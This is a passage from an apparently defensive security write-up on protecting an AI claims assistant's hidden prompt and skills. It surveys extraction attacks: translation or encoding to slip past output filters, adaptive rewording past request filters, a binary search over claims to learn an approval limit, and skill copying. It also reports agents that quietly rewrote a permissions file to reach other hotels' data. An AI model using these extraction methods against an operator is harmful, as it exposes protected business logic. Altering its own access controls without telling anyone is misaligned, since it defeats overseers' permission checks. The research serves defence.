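Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model followed the instruction to alter its answer. The filter almost completely protected the weakest model, which couldn't follow that instruction. Most successful extractions came from restructuring, since none of the three models could apply the encoding effectively. Three models from different families are weak evidence for a trend, because they differ in training as well as size. The mechanism is plausible, though, since each new transformation a model can perform gives it another form in which to output the prompt.

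The researchers also tried translation on live services. A request in English failed on Bing Chat, but one in Japanese recovered what appeared to be its prompt, probably because the service filtered only verbatim English text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they compared extractions in several languages with a publicly available prompt. The extractions agreed with one another and closely matched the public text, apart from three missing sentences and one extra. Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

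### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested the same five-word filter on three newer models from OpenAI. They ran 59 attack templates against 30 system prompts typical of commercial applications, first as written and then with a request to answer in another language. A separate language model judged whether each answer contained the prompt or a paraphrase of it.

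| Model | Original templates, no filter | Original templates, filter | Another language, no filter | Another language, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |

The filter still fails when the answer changes form. On GPT-4.1-mini, it stopped 95% of the leaks from the original templates but only 19% of those in another language. It is less clear how leakage relates to model capability. The filter stopped the smallest share of leaks on GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three models, but GPT-4.1-mini leaked more overall when asked to answer in another language.

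A filter can also fail without any special effort by the attacker. With the original templates and no defence, only 2% of attempts on GPT-5-mini produced a nearly verbatim copy of the prompt, but the judge found the prompt's meaning in 42%. The model apparently paraphrased by default, often leaving nothing for a filter to match.

A defensive text at the end of the prompt worked better than the filter in the other-language test, reducing leaks to between 3% and 9%. A language model wrote and refined this text over several rounds, using 50 other attacks to measure progress. Nobody tested the finished text against an attack adapted to it, so these results probably overstate how well it works.

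Experiments by Wang and colleagues reveal a different weakness in embedding filters. The researchers asked an agent to translate a complete skill into Chinese or restate it in other words. The ranges cover their 12 combinations of pretext and prompt structure, with no output filter.

| Form of the answer | Embedding similarity to the skill | Leakage ratio, as judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
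| Translation | 0.28–0.39 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Rewriting | 0.90–0.96 | 0.85–0.95 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.80 would catch the typical rewriting and miss the typical translation, although both disclose nearly the whole skill. A better multilingual embedding model might narrow this gap. The insurer could also translate every answer into English before comparing it.

The strongest result in favour of output filters comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They planted three credentials in a system prompt and built an automated attacker that improved its requests over up to 500 rounds of ten requests each. A filter that blocked any answer containing pieces of the prompt prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

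But this test could hardly have found a leak. The scoring program also looked for literal pieces of the prompt, so the filter would normally have blocked any answer that the program could count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrases and encoded answers. The result does show that the filter reliably removes literal copies. That is useful when a model outputs a password verbatim, but it is little evidence that the filter protects the approval rule.

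Many attackers still ask for a literal copy of the prompt. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested three ways of requesting one. Without a defence, these succeeded between 29% and 99% of the time on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A filter that checked for the whole prompt or long pieces of it cut success to between 0% and 2%. On the much smaller Llama-3, up to 32% of attempts still succeeded. An insurer with no output filter would therefore be exposed to customers who copy a request from the internet.

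### Filters on the request

Request filters are similarly weak because a customer can ask for the same thing in many ways. Deep and colleagues tested a defence that combined keyword patterns with a language model that screened each message. Of the defences they tested, it was the first to fail in the long campaigns, at round 39, after at most 390 attacks. A customer of the insurer could send that many messages in four days.

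In one campaign, the attacker learned from the blocked requests. The defence blocked a request that used the usual name for the hidden text, but one that used a different name leaked a small fragment. The attacker kept the new name and asked for the text to be compared with another instead of listed, which produced a nearly complete leak. Giving the same refusal for every cause would not have prevented this, because the attacker only needed to know which messages succeeded.

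Trained classifiers can generalise further than keyword rules. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers on a collection of attacks they had not used for training. They measured the share of attacks each classifier caught when set to flag 5% of harmless messages.

| Classifier | As released | After training on other extraction attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 | 33% | 85% |
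| PIGuard | 67% | 87% |
| LeakGauge | Not applicable | 96% |

The first two check only the customer's message. As released, they detect prompt injection in general, which may be why PromptGuard-2 missed two-thirds of the attacks.

LeakGauge, the researchers' own method, also uses the assistant's model. After the customer's message, it adds a short sentence in which the model says it will disclose its prompt. It then measures the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence, and a small neural network turns those probabilities into a risk score. An insurer that rents its model may not have access to these probabilities.

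The researchers also tried a version that used the opening words of the protected text in place of the announcement. They scored both versions by AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher risk score than a random harmless message. When they translated the protected text from English into Japanese, the version with the opening words fell from 0.92 to 0.65, while the announcement stayed at 0.98. A detector that looks for the act of disclosure may therefore cope better with a change of form than one that looks for particular words. (How many honest customers a 5% rate of false alarms would affect is a question for the test.)

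Even a good classifier processes only one message at a time, so AdvGuard adds a second stage that compares messages across a session. This comparison matters most when a customer combines several answers.

### Whether any text filter can be enough

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito argue that an attacker could in principle get past any output filter. The model outputs the protected text in a changed form, the filter compares this output with the original, and the attacker reverses the change on their own computer. To block this every time, the filter would have to recognise the result of every transformation the model can perform. There is no limit to the number of such transformations, and models can perform more of them as they improve.

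The argument is persuasive for filters that compare strings or embeddings, but it doesn't prove that every filter must fail. The customer still has to get the model to comply. She also usually has to describe T in her message, so a filter that reads the whole conversation would see that description and could reverse the change too. Such a filter would need to be about as capable as the assistant, and it would be slower. In the tests by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, a language model that judged each request added more than two seconds, compared with about ten milliseconds for LeakGauge.

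The insurer can also limit the forms in which leaked text reaches the customer. Its server could strip out inserted symbols, decode common encodings and translate each answer into English before the comparison. It could also refuse to send encoded text, which no policyholder needs, but it can't refuse translations if some customers speak other languages. Summaries are the hardest to exclude because explaining a claim decision often means summarising the rule behind it.

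An imperfect filter still slows extraction. Suppose each message has a 2% chance of disclosing the approval amount, and a filter stops nine out of ten disclosures. The chance per message falls to 0.2%, and the customer needs 347 messages instead of 35 for an even chance of success. At 100 messages a day, that takes four days instead of one, and the blocks give the insurer's staff time to notice her. The benefit lasts only until she finds a form that the filter passes and can use it to ask for everything else.

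### What to write down

The threat model should let the attacker choose any form for the answer. It can name broad classes of transformation as examples, but limiting the attacker to a fixed list would leave the insurer unprotected against customers who used other transformations.

The attacker may write in any language and ask for the answer in any form the model can produce, including a translation, an encoding, a restructured version or a summary. She may convert the answer back with her own software. She may also learn from each blocked request and change the wording or form of the next one. An answer in any form counts as a leak if she can recover protected information from it.

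## Combining answers

A customer can combine several answers to learn something hidden, even when each answer is harmless on its own. She can collect fragments of the hidden text over many requests, or work out a hidden rule from how the assistant handles ordinary claims. The two methods need different defences because ordinary claim decisions contain no hidden text for a filter to find.

### Collecting fragments

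The insurer decided to protect its water-damage skill but tolerate leaks of small fragments. Suppose the skill has 40 paragraphs of 25 words each, 1,000 words in total, and the output filter allows up to 30 of those words per answer. A customer who asks about a different step each time could collect all 40 paragraphs in 40 messages. The filter would pass every answer, and she would need only two conversations and less than half of her daily allowance. The limit therefore has to apply to the total an account receives across all answers. The insurer could record which paragraphs have appeared in a customer's answers and stop after five, although paraphrases would make that record unreliable.

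A single fact can leak in the same way. Suppose the approval limit is one of 200 possible amounts, the multiples of £10 up to £2,000. Each denial of a wrong guess rules out one amount, so 199 denials reveal the limit, and the customer can send that many messages in two days. She would need far fewer if the assistant also answered comparisons, such as whether the limit is above £1,000, since that answer alone removes half the possibilities. The insurer's uniform refusal should cover denials and comparisons as well as confirmations.

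### Finding the approval limit in eight claims

Even if the assistant refuses every question about the limit, the customer can submit claims. Each one comes back as "approved" or "referred", and the insurer approves only claims below the limit. She chooses each amount to split the remaining possible limits roughly in half.

| Claim | Amount | Decision | Possible limits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | Referred | 100 |
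| 2 | £500 | Approved | 50 |
| 3 | £750 | Referred | 25 |
| 4 | £630 | Approved | 12 |
| 5 | £690 | Approved | 6 |
| 6 | £720 | Approved | 3 |
| 7 | £730 | Approved | 2 |
| 8 | £740 | Approved | 1 (£750) |

Eight well-chosen claims always identify the limit, even though no answer mentions it. Each decision provides at most one bit of information, and distinguishing 200 possible limits takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Moving the limit from the prompt to the server wouldn't prevent this, because the server would return the same decisions.

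The method depends on choosing each claim after seeing the previous decision. Tsai and colleagues prove this for a cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who chooses B tasks one after another can always locate the cutoff to within 1/2^(B+1), but if the B tasks are fixed in advance, the error can be 1/(2(B + 1)) or more. For eight tasks, these bounds are 1/512 and 1/18 of the scale. In the insurer's case, eight claims fixed in advance could leave 23 possible limits. Honest customers who compare their decisions on a forum haven't chosen the amounts, so they would need many more claims, but there may be many such customers.

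A single message can also ask for more than one decision. The attack by Tsai and colleagues submits seven cases, ordered by size, as one task. Seven decisions divide the range into eight parts, so three messages would be enough to find a limit among 200 possible values. If the assistant accepts several claims in a message, the query budget has to count decisions rather than messages.

The attack would be hard to carry out at the insurer because each claim needs an invoice, an invented claim is fraud, and few households have eight losses in a year. These obstacles disappear if customers can find out from the assistant whether a draft claim would go through automatically, or if they can withdraw a claim after seeing the decision. The insurer should look for such features before worrying about the prompt's wording.

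### When some decisions are wrong

Errors in the decisions increase the number of claims she needs. If each decision is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it provides at most

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. Putting C into Kaneko and Baldwin's bound for a secret with K equally likely values gives the minimum number of claims. (Tsai and colleagues prove an equivalent bound.) The table applies it to the 200 possible limits and an attacker who accepts a 5% chance of error. The last column is for a simple method that repeats every step of the search and follows the majority.

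| Wrong decisions | Information per decision | Claims that any method needs, at least | Claims with simple repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 9 | 40 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 12 | 56 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 23 | 120 |

The first row comes from counting, since seven yes-or-no decisions can't distinguish 200 amounts. Repetition helps only if errors are independent. If the assistant always makes the same mistake on the same claim, the customer has to vary the details.

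The insurer may refer a small claim because an invoice is missing or for a random check, but it would probably never automatically approve a claim above the limit. She can therefore trust an approval and has to repeat only the claims that are referred. If the insurer refers 20% of small claims at random, a claim below the limit would be referred three times in a row less than 1% of the time. She could then find the right limit with at most 24 claims and a probability of about 94% or more.

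Random checks therefore do little to hide the limit, but they make knowing it less useful. If a customer knows the limit and files five false claims below it, there is a 67% chance that a person reviews at least one of them.

### Older work on databases

Researchers met a similar problem in statistical databases, which answer questions about groups of people but should keep individual records secret. An obvious rule is to refuse questions about very small groups. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that users can almost always get around this rule by adding other people to the small group and subtracting them afterwards.

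Suppose the insurer publishes totals for any group of at least ten customers. A neighbour asks for the total paid to all 60 customers in a street and gets £48,000. She then asks for the total paid to the 59 who aren't dentists and gets £41,000. Both groups are large enough, but the difference shows that the one dentist received £7,000.

*Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies databases that add errors to their answers. If a database holds one secret bit about each of n people, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct nearly all the bits unless the errors are at least on the order of √n. With 10,000 people, counts would have to be off by something like 100 to prevent this.

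With language models too, checking each answer separately doesn't limit what many answers reveal together, and small random errors tend to average out.

The guarantees are harder to apply to a language model. A database has fixed records and a precise query language, so its operator can calculate what a set of answers discloses. Customers can ask a language model anything, and nobody can list in advance what every possible reply would reveal. The model's mistakes are a bad substitute for deliberate noise, because nobody has chosen their size and they may be the same every time. Adding noise deliberately is also harder to justify, because a wrong claim decision harms a customer, whereas a statistician can still use a slightly wrong total.

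### Inferential adversaries

Glukhov, Han and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024). They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, such as the customer with eight claims, who tries to learn forbidden information from outputs that may all be permissible.

They measure her success by how far the answers raise her belief in the truth. If she gives the correct answer probability p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

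p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

For the approval limit, p₀ is 1/200. After four claims, 12 possibilities remain and the leakage is only 0.34 bits, although the customer is halfway through the search. After the eighth claim, the leakage is 7.64 bits. The formula measures the damage reasonably well, since a customer with 12 candidates can't yet exploit the limit with confidence. But an insurer that used it to decide when to suspend an account would act too late.

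In the experiment, a small attacking model received dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. It broke them into innocuous questions, put these to a larger model and combined the answers. A safety filter checked every question and answer. For comparison, the researchers ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting its request.

| Attacking model and subject | Leakage, innocuous questions | Leakage, PAIR | Filter alerts per attack, innocuous questions | Filter alerts per attack, PAIR |
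|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The innocuous questions extracted more in all four comparisons and caused fewer alerts, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.317). The secrets were facts the larger model had learned in training, so the results are weak evidence about hidden prompts. But they show that a filter can check every exchange and still miss the information that the exchanges reveal together.

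Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that limits the total leakage makes the model less useful. One such defence sometimes returns an empty answer, and does so more often when the worst-case leakage is high. With this defence, the insurer's assistant would withhold some claim decisions, which are the reason customers use it.

### output2prompt and its blind spot

The trained reconstruction model Willison commented on, output2prompt, was an early attempt to infer a prompt from normal answers. For system prompts, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) put four requests to GPT-3.5, which produced 64 short answers about what the assistant is, what users can ask it and when it is useful. These requests are normal in that they don't try to override anything, but they ask the assistant about itself, which a customer who only submits claims wouldn't do.

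After training on 25,000 synthetic prompts, output2prompt scored 98.1 out of 100 for semantic similarity on new synthetic prompts, but only 36.8 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, it scored 89.9 and 6.4, capturing the general meaning but little of the wording. Its reconstructions were about 200 tokens long regardless of the original's length, so it would reduce the insurer's 900-word prompt to a summary.

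The output2prompt paper describes a more serious limitation. If a prompt tells the assistant to change its role when the user types a particular word, output2prompt recovers only the default role, because none of the answers depend on the other role. Similarly, the approval rule affects an answer only when the assistant has a claim to decide, so 64 general answers about the assistant would probably not reveal it. An attacker who wants the rule has to choose tasks whose results depend on it.

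### How Daydreaming chooses its tasks

Daydreaming (Tsai et al., August 2026) does this for whole skills. The attacker knows only the skill's public name and description, and in the main experiments she sees only finished results. She never asks for the skill or for an opinion on her copy. Her own AI model carries out most of the attack, in three stages.

1. It guesses 14 to 18 properties of the skill, such as a cutoff or the order of the results, and lists alternatives for each. It then designs a task whose result would differ between the alternatives. Running the same task on an agent without the skill shows which behaviour is specific to the skill.
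2. It drafts six complete plans for the skill and compares them in pairs. The service receives a task only if the two plans predict different results. The plan that better matches the real result survives, and the model revises it.
3. It writes the actual files, tests different versions against the results it has already collected, and requests at most one new usable result per file.

Suppose two drafts of the water-damage skill differ only on whether damp in the next room belongs to the same claim. The attacker would test them by submitting a claim with damp in the next room. If the drafts differed only in which file contains that rule, no task could distinguish them, so she would not make the call.

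The attack could use up to 96 calls per skill but needed a median of about 32, which is a third of the insurer's daily allowance per customer. It succeeded with an input detector, a non-disclosure instruction and an output filter all switched on. The same detector rejected 251 of 252 requests from an older attack that uses direct requests for the skill.

### What the copies were worth

Tsai and colleagues attacked seven skills and tested the copies on five new tasks. They report how much of the original skill's benefit a copy recovered, compared with an agent that had no skill:

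recovery = (score with copy − score without skill) / (score with original − score without skill)

One score is the share of checks passed during the work, and the other is the share of tasks completed.

| Agent's skill | Checks passed | Recovery | Tasks completed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Copied from a service running GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 35.8% | 37.1% | 18.2% |
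| Copied from a service running Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 71.6% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| Copied from a service running Kimi K3 | 80.6% | 86.8% | 54.3% | 72.7% |
| Original | 84.3% | 100% | 62.9% | 100% |

The headline figure of 86.8% is the best result among the three models. For the other two, the copies recovered less than a third of the benefit in completed tasks. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On network intrusion, where the skill consisted of detection thresholds, the original completed every run and the copies completed none. On two other tasks, the Kimi K3 copy did better than the original, which raised that copy's average.

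A simpler attack with 40 tasks planned in advance completed more tasks than Daydreaming on two of the three models but passed fewer checks on all three. Adapting each task to earlier results clearly improved how the copy behaved while working, but the effect on its finished work is less certain.

The results also vary a lot between runs. When Tsai and colleagues repeated the attack on Claude Opus 5 as a baseline for testing extra defences, the copy passed 39.5% of the checks, fewer than an agent with no skill. They conclude that none of the four added defences reduced both scores. However, the baseline attack hadn't produced a useful copy, so this test can't show whether those defences would stop a successful attack.

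The copies contained few of the originals' exact numbers. In the copies from Claude Opus 5, the researchers found one of 104 constants exactly, five to within 1%, and one of 31 threshold rules, partly because Daydreaming tests at most four cutoffs per skill and narrows each only once. A customer who wants only the insurer's approval limit can use all her claims to look for it. A competitor copying the water-damage skill, however, could reproduce much of its behaviour in a day or two but would probably get many of its figures wrong.

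### What no task can reveal

Tsai and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only task results can't always identify a skill's exact source text. For example, the attacker couldn't distinguish two versions of the water-damage skill that differ only in a date inside a reference file the assistant never opens.

1. Before the first task, the attacker has seen nothing that depends on the version, so she chooses the same task in both cases.
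2. The date doesn't affect the work, so each possible result is equally likely under both versions.
3. Her second task depends only on what she has seen, so it doesn't depend on the version either. The same holds for every later task.
4. Her final guess therefore has the same probabilities under both versions. If she names the first version with probability q, she names the second with probability at most 1 − q.

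If both versions are equally likely beforehand, her chance of being right is at most

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

Running more tasks or seeing the tool calls doesn't help the user. The proof requires text that has no effect on anything she observes, which is why the example uses an unopened file. A sentence in the model's context might slightly change the wording of an answer, so the proof may not apply to it.

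The proof offers the insurer little reassurance, since it covers unused dates and comments but not the approval limit, which is worth hiding because it changes decisions. The proof does imply that a competitor could copy the skill without reproducing its exact wording, so the insurer shouldn't treat the absence of that wording as a sign that nobody copied it.

### How AdvGuard links messages

AdvGuard (Nayan and colleagues, October 2026) looks for attacks spread over several messages. It relies on the similarity between an attacker's attempts as she rewords a request or returns to the same subject.

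1. A classifier scores each message for signs of extraction, and AdvGuard blocks the message if the score reaches 0.8.
2. AdvGuard compares every message that passes with the earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar, provided the similarity is high enough. The researchers set the threshold using 10,000 harmless messages.
3. Once a linked group has 30 messages, AdvGuard adds up the similarities of its links. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals.
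4. Honest work such as editing a letter can produce high totals too, so a small neural network classifies the pattern of links. In one group, each message may build on the last, while in another they all return to one question. If the network classifies a group as extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed messages from four attacks into harmless traffic. Recall is the share of attack messages that AdvGuard caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flagged.

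| Harmless traffic | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Five collections of single messages | 91.1–100% | 0–3.4% |
| Three collections of real conversations | 100% | 1.3–3.4% |

Linking seems to account for much of this. In a separate test on conversations, the first step alone caught 69% of attack messages, and the later steps raised that to 100%.

AdvGuard cut exact recovery of the prompt from 73–95% of cases to at most 1% against the two attacks that adapt to its refusals. Semantic similarity to the true prompt fell from 0.81–0.99 to 0.02–0.25. The test used four small open models, including GPT-2 from 2019, so the insurer would have to repeat it on its own models.

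AdvGuard also did well against attacks it hadn't seen. When the researchers left one of the four attacks out of the training data and tested on it, average recall was 99.98%. But all four attacks use messages designed to draw out hidden text or override instructions, and a customer who submits claims doesn't send messages like that.

### Whether AdvGuard could detect ordinary claims

Nayan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who sends only ordinary tasks, so the result has to be inferred from the design. The classifier in the first step would find little to flag in a claim for £630 of water damage, because it was trained on messages that ask for instructions, override them or try to trick the model into repeating them.

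The second step might link the eight claims, since they would resemble one another. However, an honest customer's claims also resemble one another, and the attacker could vary hers by reporting a burst pipe, then a stolen bicycle, then a cracked window.

Eight messages are also too few for the remaining steps, which need a group of at least 30. In one test, recall fell to 61.8% with a minimum of ten and to 45.2% with a minimum of five, even for attacks that do ask for the prompt. The insurer allows only 25 messages per conversation, so if it treated each conversation as a session, the graph would never be large enough to classify, whatever the attack. The insurer would have to link messages across all of an account's conversations, for longer than the 24 hours after which AdvGuard might reset its graph.

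Even a group of 30 claims would probably not expose the attacker. The neural network receives the strength of each link and how the links connect, but not the amounts or decisions, so it can't detect that the claims are converging on £750. Daydreaming's 32 tasks would reach the minimum only if AdvGuard linked nearly all of them, which is unlikely because the attack tests many different properties.

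AdvGuard would therefore probably miss both attacks, although it may still catch a customer who collects the skill paragraph by paragraph with similar questions. The insurer has better evidence of the attack that uses claims, because in its claims records it could easily spot eight claims from one policy that move up and down towards a single amount, or a series of drafts that a customer withdraws after the decision. A copied skill is harder to detect because the tasks have no such pattern.

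### Changing the insurer's claim

The insurer originally wanted to say that a customer does not learn the approval amount, but it can't promise that for anyone who can submit eight claims. The threat model can instead state that the assistant's conversation reveals nothing beyond what the decisions reveal. The insurer can control the number of decisions separately.

The attacker may combine every answer, refusal and claim decision that her account receives, across conversations and months, for as long as the hidden text stays the same. Fragments of the skill that she obtains separately count together. The assistant's replies leak information about the approval limit if they let her narrow it down further than her claim decisions alone would. The security claim does not cover a limit that she works out from those decisions alone, or a copy of the skill's behaviour that she builds from the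 results of ordinary work. To make the limit harder to work out from decisions, the insurer caps the number of decisions per policy, gives none on drafts and checks some small claims at random.

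## What a defence may and may not rely on

The insurer's security claim assumes that the gateway and the output filter work as designed. Every defence depends on assumptions like this, and they are safe only if the customer can't make them false with the access the threat model gives her. She has a valid account, can send any messages she likes and can edit her browser's requests.

### An instruction to keep quiet

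A defence should not assume that the model will obey a secrecy instruction, because a customer can defeat the instruction simply by asking. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, sent published extraction requests to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of ten repeats gave consistent text and two researchers agreed. By this standard, 1,064 applications leaked, and the rate on each platform was between 81.0% and 93.5%.

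About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had an instruction against disclosure. How often such instructions fail also depends on how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one. Even if all of them did, the leak rate among applications with an instruction would be 553 / (553 + 136), or about 80%.

In controlled tests, telling a model to keep its prompt secret has shown some benefit. In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024), Liang, Hu and colleagues added a sentence asking Llama 2 not to disclose its instructions, and exact extraction fell from 37% to 29%. A secrecy instruction also reduced the number of keywords that ExtraHerO recovered. Das and colleagues call instruction-based defences effective, but they tested only requests written by hand. *Just Ask* describes its 18.4% reduction as the practical upper bound for instructions on models available only through an API,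 but a test of one detailed instruction on four models is too narrow to support that conclusion. An instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but the security claim can't depend on it.

Yang and colleagues explain the failures through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They measured

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

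where A_def is the average attention on the defensive instruction and A_adv is the average attention on the attacker's request. Successful attacks tended to have a lower ratio than failed ones, starting with the first token of the answer. The researchers then built a defence called AREA, which places trained numerical vectors after the instruction to draw attention back to it. Leakage fell sharply. However, they also trained the vectors to produce a refusal, so the improvement doesn't prove that lost attention caused the leaks.

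### Kerckhoffs's principle

The customer may also know how the defence works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on a secret design and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret. An army can choose a new key in minutes, but a new cipher requires new equipment and training for everyone who uses it. The design will also probably leak eventually, because so many people need to know it.

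Few parts of the claims assistant work like a key, which can be replaced if it leaks. The insurer can replace a planted random string at any time, but writing a new skill doesn't make a copied one worthless. The wording of a secrecy instruction is an especially poor secret to rely on, because it sits in the same context as the text it protects. In 0.8% of the leaks that Yang and colleagues analysed, mostly on one platform, the extracted text included internal instructions such as rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections.

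A test that follows the principle gives the attacker the defence's design. Yang and colleagues tested AREA this way by writing requests aimed at its mechanism, for example by placing a long harmless passage before the request. On a leakage scale from 1 to 10, the four kinds of request scored between 6.09 and 7.54 without a defence and between 1.00 and 1.34 with AREA.

In a harder test, a program rewrote its requests for 90 rounds, and the researchers kept those whose answers were closest to the true prompt. Semantic similarity to the prompt rose to about 0.67, compared with at most 0.13 in the first test, and most of the leaks were paraphrases. This test assumes a stronger attacker than a customer, who can't compare her results with the true prompt, but it shows how much a defence's score can depend on the attacker.

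### Single messages and secret rules

Eight ordinary claims can reveal the approval limit, so a defence can't rely only on judging each message separately. Small error rates also add up. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tests each answer for signs of the hidden prompt, and its default setting aims to let no more than 5% of leaking answers pass as harmless. Even that rate could be too high against a customer who may send 1,000 messages a month.

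Secrecy doesn't enforce a rule either, so the insurer's server checks the account before allowing an override. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected web-reading tool and steal configuration files. Keeping the prompt secret might have delayed them, but anyone who guessed how the tool worked could still have abused it.

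### Checks that must exist

A defence may rely on authentication, server-side permission checks and a gateway that every request passes through. Ordinary code performs these functions, so a customer can't get an exception by wording a request persuasively. However, the insurer has to confirm that it has these controls.

Software for building agents may not check users' permissions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them could limit which tools a model could call, but none checked by default whether the user was allowed to make a call with those particular values. In a demonstration, LangChain ran a call that redirected a simulated merchant's payments to an attacker's account. An insurer that uses such software has to add the check itself.

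| Assumption | Test from a customer's account | Result that disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication works | Send requests with no login token, an expired token and a token with an altered account number | The server accepts any of them |
| The server authorises every tool call | Ask each tool directly for another customer's claim | The server checks the tool's name but not who owns the claim |
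| Every request passes through the gateway | Look for other routes to the model, such as an address used by an old version of the app | Messages sent there avoid the filter or the message limit |

### Two ways to model the language model

A threat model can assume that the language model is likely to leak, or that the attacker fully controls it. Nayan and colleagues make the first assumption in designing AdvGuard. Under this assumption, the model often refuses but may disclose anything in its context, so the defence tries to make disclosure rarer. Under the second, the model makes whatever tool calls the attacker wants and passes on everything it reads.

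| | Likely to leak | Under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the defence | Fewer or less useful disclosures | Limits on what the model can reach |
| Evidence needed | Measured leak rates for a stated attacker and model | An examination of the server's permissions and the text it sends to the model |
| Effect of a new model | The insurer has to measure again | None, if the server stays the same |
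| Suitable use at the insurer | The water-damage skill, which the model has to read | Claim overrides, other customers' records and the staff tool definitions |

Under the second view, which is pessimistic about the model, the insurer doesn't have to estimate how persuasive a customer might be. It instead assumes that she already has any hidden text in her context. The model needs to see the skill, so the insurer needs the first view for that, but it can apply the second to everything the model doesn't need to see.

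### The Stochastic Deputy

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) base a complete defence on the second view. They studied their own organisation's system, which keeps the records of many hotels in one database. The title refers to the confused deputy, a program with broad authority that an attacker tricks into using that authority on her behalf. They call a language model a stochastic deputy because its choices can vary between identical requests and it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

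Their attacker has four powers:

- She can put any text into the model's context, which they treat as complete control over its tool calls and arguments.
- She can send any request to the tool server, including one with forged headers.
- She has a valid account with few permissions.
- She can read everything that the tools return to the model.

She can't forge the login service's digital signature, obtain the database password, or run or change code on the server. She can do about the same things as the insurer's customer, except that she doesn't have to persuade the model first.

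The defence aims to guarantee that

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), for all hotels t in E(p)

where E(p) is the set of hotels that user p may see, and σ is any sequence of tool calls. In words, the calls return only records from permitted hotels. The argument has three steps.

1. No tool has a parameter that can widen the set of hotels, so nothing the model writes can change E(p).
2. The server reads E(p) from a signed login token, which the attacker can't forge.
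3. Code below the tools limits every database query to the hotels in E(p), including any linked tables. Without this last part, a query for one hotel's bookings could return guest details that belong to another. In the worst link they found, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's records.

Baig and colleagues tested the first step in a 373-trial experiment with eight model configurations. A user had permission for three hotels but was working in one. In the most informative trials, the user asked to compare that hotel with another of the three, which sounds like an ordinary business request.

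| Tool design | Trials | Other hotel's data returned through the tool | Other hotel's data obtained another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names a hotel, and the server checks the user's permission | 41 | 26 | 0 |
| The same, with an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| The model can't name a hotel | 56 | 0 | 12 |

With the first design, the server granted every attempt because the user had permission for the other hotel. The check worked correctly but allowed more than the task required.

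The instruction's perfect result comes from few models. Claude returned the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it. The other 15 trials with the instruction used GPT-5.6 models, which had returned nothing without it either, so those trials don't show that it helped. The comparison did not include Gemini or an older GPT model, both of which had complied every time without the instruction.

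The 12 leaks in the last row show how the second step can fail. The experiment stored the permitted hotel in an unprotected file, and some agents could run commands on the same computer. Eleven Gemini agents and one GPT agent changed the file or wrote a new one, and none told the user. The real system uses signed tokens, and its server rejected all seven kinds of invalid login that the researchers tried, including a token with altered permissions. The insurer therefore has to keep whatever identifies the customer somewhere the model can't change or replace it.

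The production system is weaker than the best version of the design because its filter is in the application's code, so any code that bypasses the filter can read every hotel's data. The researchers also found ordinary programming errors. For example, one part of the login code accepted digits from any script, so group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. The argument therefore still depends on correct code, even though it no longer depends on how the model behaves.

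The design limits which database records the tools return, but a customer could still extract any instruction or tool definition in the context.

### Loading only the tools each user may call

The insurer can apply the same reasoning to its staff tools by keeping their definitions out of customers' requests.

1. The server identifies the user from her login and ignores anything she says about herself in the conversation.
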